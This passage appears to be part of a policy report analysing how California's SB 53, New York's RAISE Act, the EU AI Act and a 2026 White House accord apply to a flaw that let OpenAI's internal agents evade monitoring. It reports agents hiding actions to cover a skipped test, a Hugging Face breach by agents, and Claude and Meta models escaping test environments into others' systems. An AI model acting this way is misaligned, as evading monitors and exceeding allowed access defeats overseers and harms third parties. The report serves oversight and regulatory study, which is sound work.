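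The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, which is close to the danger that the October flaw created. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

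Two researchers showing that an agent could evade monitoring does not count as an incident under SB 53, because the model must actually have used deception. Even real use of the exploit might not have counted, because the deception must also show a materially increased "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that hid its actions to cover up a skipped test would probably fall well short of that threshold.

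The Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable either. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The other three kinds of incident require a death, an injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. If OpenAI did report the breach to the state, the public may not know, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries of the reports.

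The 15 days also start when the developer discovers the incident, and a flaw that hides agents' actions makes discovery less likely. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it doesn't require them to search old records after learning that their monitors had a gap.

The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which is its nearest equivalent to a maintenance duty. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including those from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess whether its safeguards work.

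This makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose them. If OpenAI's framework promised to test its monitors for weaknesses every quarter, missing a test would break the law. A faulty monitor probably wouldn't break the law if the framework promised only monitoring appropriate to the risk. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. One of OpenAI's heaviest users of agents consumes $1 million worth of computing, at customer prices, in about six weeks.

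SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If monitoring counts as managing that risk, OpenAI could face a penalty if it falsely said it had patched the flaw and had no reasonable basis for believing so. An honest and reasonable mistake would not break the law.

The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are among the most likely to notice a broken monitor. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

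This part of the law does not protect an engineer who tells outside evaluators, such as METR or Apollo Research, about a gap in monitoring, though other California laws might. The omission matters at OpenAI, where one of the safety researchers fired in October says the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, required nothing of OpenAI in July because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

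The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Even if the act had been in force, it would have treated the October flaw in much the same way as SB 53.

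New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The shorter deadline would help with an incident that someone had noticed, but not with a flaw that no agent is known to have used. In a January 2026 analysis of these laws, Kwon and Casper also found that the RAISE Act lacked SB 53's whistleblower protections. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that staff used solely in California.

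The act leaves the content of the safeguards largely to developers, but regulation could strengthen it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended version gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department might set requirements for testing monitors, which would give developers an actual duty to maintain them.

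### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2025. A Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out in more detail how developers can comply.

Whether the Act covers internal use depends on how one reads it. Kwon and Casper point out that its rules extend to a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use". Its research exemption is meant for systems built solely for scientific work, so agents that speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify. On this reading, the Act covers internal use within the EU, but it is less clear how it applies to agents working for OpenAI's staff in the United States.

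Where the Code applies, it comes closer to imposing a maintenance duty than either state law does. Companies must assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. A company that had never checked whether agents could evade its monitors would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. But the Code lets companies define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so a company could class its internal environment as low-risk and use lighter safeguards there.

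The Code might also have required OpenAI to report the flaw even if no agent had used it. A company must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined". If OpenAI had justified using a model partly by saying that its monitors would catch misbehaviour, learning that agents could evade those monitors would seem to undermine the justification. OpenAI would then have to update its detailed report on the model.

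That duty may not apply to the models that matter most here. According to Kwon and Casper, a company must submit the detailed reports only when it places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. This is hard to reconcile with another part of their reading, in which a model built into a working internal system counts as being on the market. If that is right, the company should have to submit the detailed report for that model too.

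The Code's rules on serious incidents apply even to unreleased models and cover events such as serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face attack looks much more like a serious incident under the Code than a critical safety incident under California law, but an unused exploit does not look like a serious incident under the Code.

As originally passed, the Act let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. The researchers' findings describe OpenAI's system as it stood on or before 21 July 2026.

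### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that can let internal AI systems escape oversight: unclear scope, compliance checks that can't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. They write about the AI systems themselves, but the gaps also affect oversight of the monitors.

The laws' unclear scope is the smallest problem in this case. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they review risks and safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. OpenAI's ordinary research agents would count as extensive use under any sensible definition, since by August they were running for about three workdays for every workday a human put in. The experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because only a few staff used it.

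The timing of compliance checks matters more. Under both state laws, large developers send regulators confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March it may have quite different abilities, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. Monitoring systems also change quickly, so a serious flaw could appear and disappear between two summaries. OpenAI expanded its monitoring that summer, so a summary from June could have been out of date by August.

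The most serious gap is regulators' lack of information. The summaries do not have to include test data or raw logs, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to verify them. If OpenAI had told California in June that its monitoring worked well, officials could not have discovered the flaw from the summary, whereas the researchers who found it had read OpenAI's code and interviewed its engineers. New York's requirement that large developers register every two years would not help either, because it identifies only the companies, not the systems they use internally.

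California's Office of Emergency Services may nevertheless have learned of the flaw before the public did. OpenAI owed the office a summary of the summer exercise if it treated the exercise as an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. There is a fair case for treating it that way, because the exercise concerned whether agents could get around oversight, which SB 53 lists as a source of such risk. But the law requires the office to review only incident reports, not these summaries, so the office could receive a warning about a faulty monitor and have no duty to follow it up.

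It is unconfirmed whether California has amended SB 53 or the EU has changed its rules for these models since January 2026, or whether any regulator has taken action over internal use.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by then OpenAI was not the only signatory whose models had gone beyond their tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

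Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's wording on four layers of protection. Companies are to have internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment and prevent the models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

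The October flaw was in OpenAI's monitoring system, which is part of the internal controls. Outsiders found it two months before the accord existed. Under the accord, the internal team would be expected to catch such a flaw, because the accord gives it the job of checking the monitoring. If the team missed it, the outside auditor should catch it. The board committee would be unlikely to find such a flaw itself, but it could insist on evidence that the patches work.

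On paper, the accord addresses the October flaw more directly than any of the laws, but its wording has a weakness. The internal team and the auditor are to establish whether the monitoring is "operating as intended", and a system can do that and still be easy to evade. An auditor could confirm that the monitors are running and that alerts reach the right people without trying to get past the monitors. An auditor who tested the system only against the company's plan could have approved the lack of misalignment monitoring on the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach.

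The accord's controls are to operate "during training and deployment". If deployment means release to outsiders, as it does in SB 53, the accord would cover much internal use only as part of training, or not at all. That narrow reading would be strange given the incidents that preceded the accord, but a company that wanted to avoid the controls might adopt it.

The signatories originally had no deadlines. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review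 compliance.

This order means auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI has an advantage because it had already brought in embedded assessors, though their assignments cover only parts of its work.

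The main objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it in court. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Trump answered that the accord is "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

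A public promise to the president puts some pressure on a company, especially when its rivals have made the same promise and the deadlines are known. That pressure works best for things outsiders can see, such as whether the company has hired an auditor. It is much weaker for the quality of a monitoring system, which could fall short for months without anyone outside the company knowing. Self-policing also depends on the company's own monitors, and the October flaw was in those monitors.

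The accord would have more force if companies wrote its commitments into the frameworks they must publish under SB 53. A company that promised in its framework to have an outside auditor test its monitoring would face a penalty in California if it failed to do so. But companies would again choose whether to make that promise.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, also objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give a narrow assignment to a firm that had helped design its controls, another could allow a thorough examination, and both could say they had complied. Desai's own firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. The summer exercise at OpenAI succeeded because the researchers had deep access and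 were looking for ways around the monitors. The accord's description of the auditor's job does not guarantee that an auditor would have that access or look for such workarounds.

### Proposals for stronger laws

The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill proposed in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain developers' code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Kwon and Casper found two problems with applying it to internal use. Officials would need to know what to request and from whom, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. An agent used only inside OpenAI could therefore evade the company's monitors without triggering the ban.

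Whether the bill has advanced since January is unconfirmed. In September 2026 OpenAI was still urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was calling for robust federal regulation. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national standard could leave less oversight of internal use than California has now.

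Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405. The provisions Xinhua describes regulate auditors and do not make audits compulsory, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out certain audits. These measures would partly answer Desai's question about who is qualified, but would not oblige OpenAI to let any auditor examine its monitoring.

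A newer California bill would go further and place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December. If the bill passed, arrangements like the one that uncovered the October flaw would no longer require a company's invitation.
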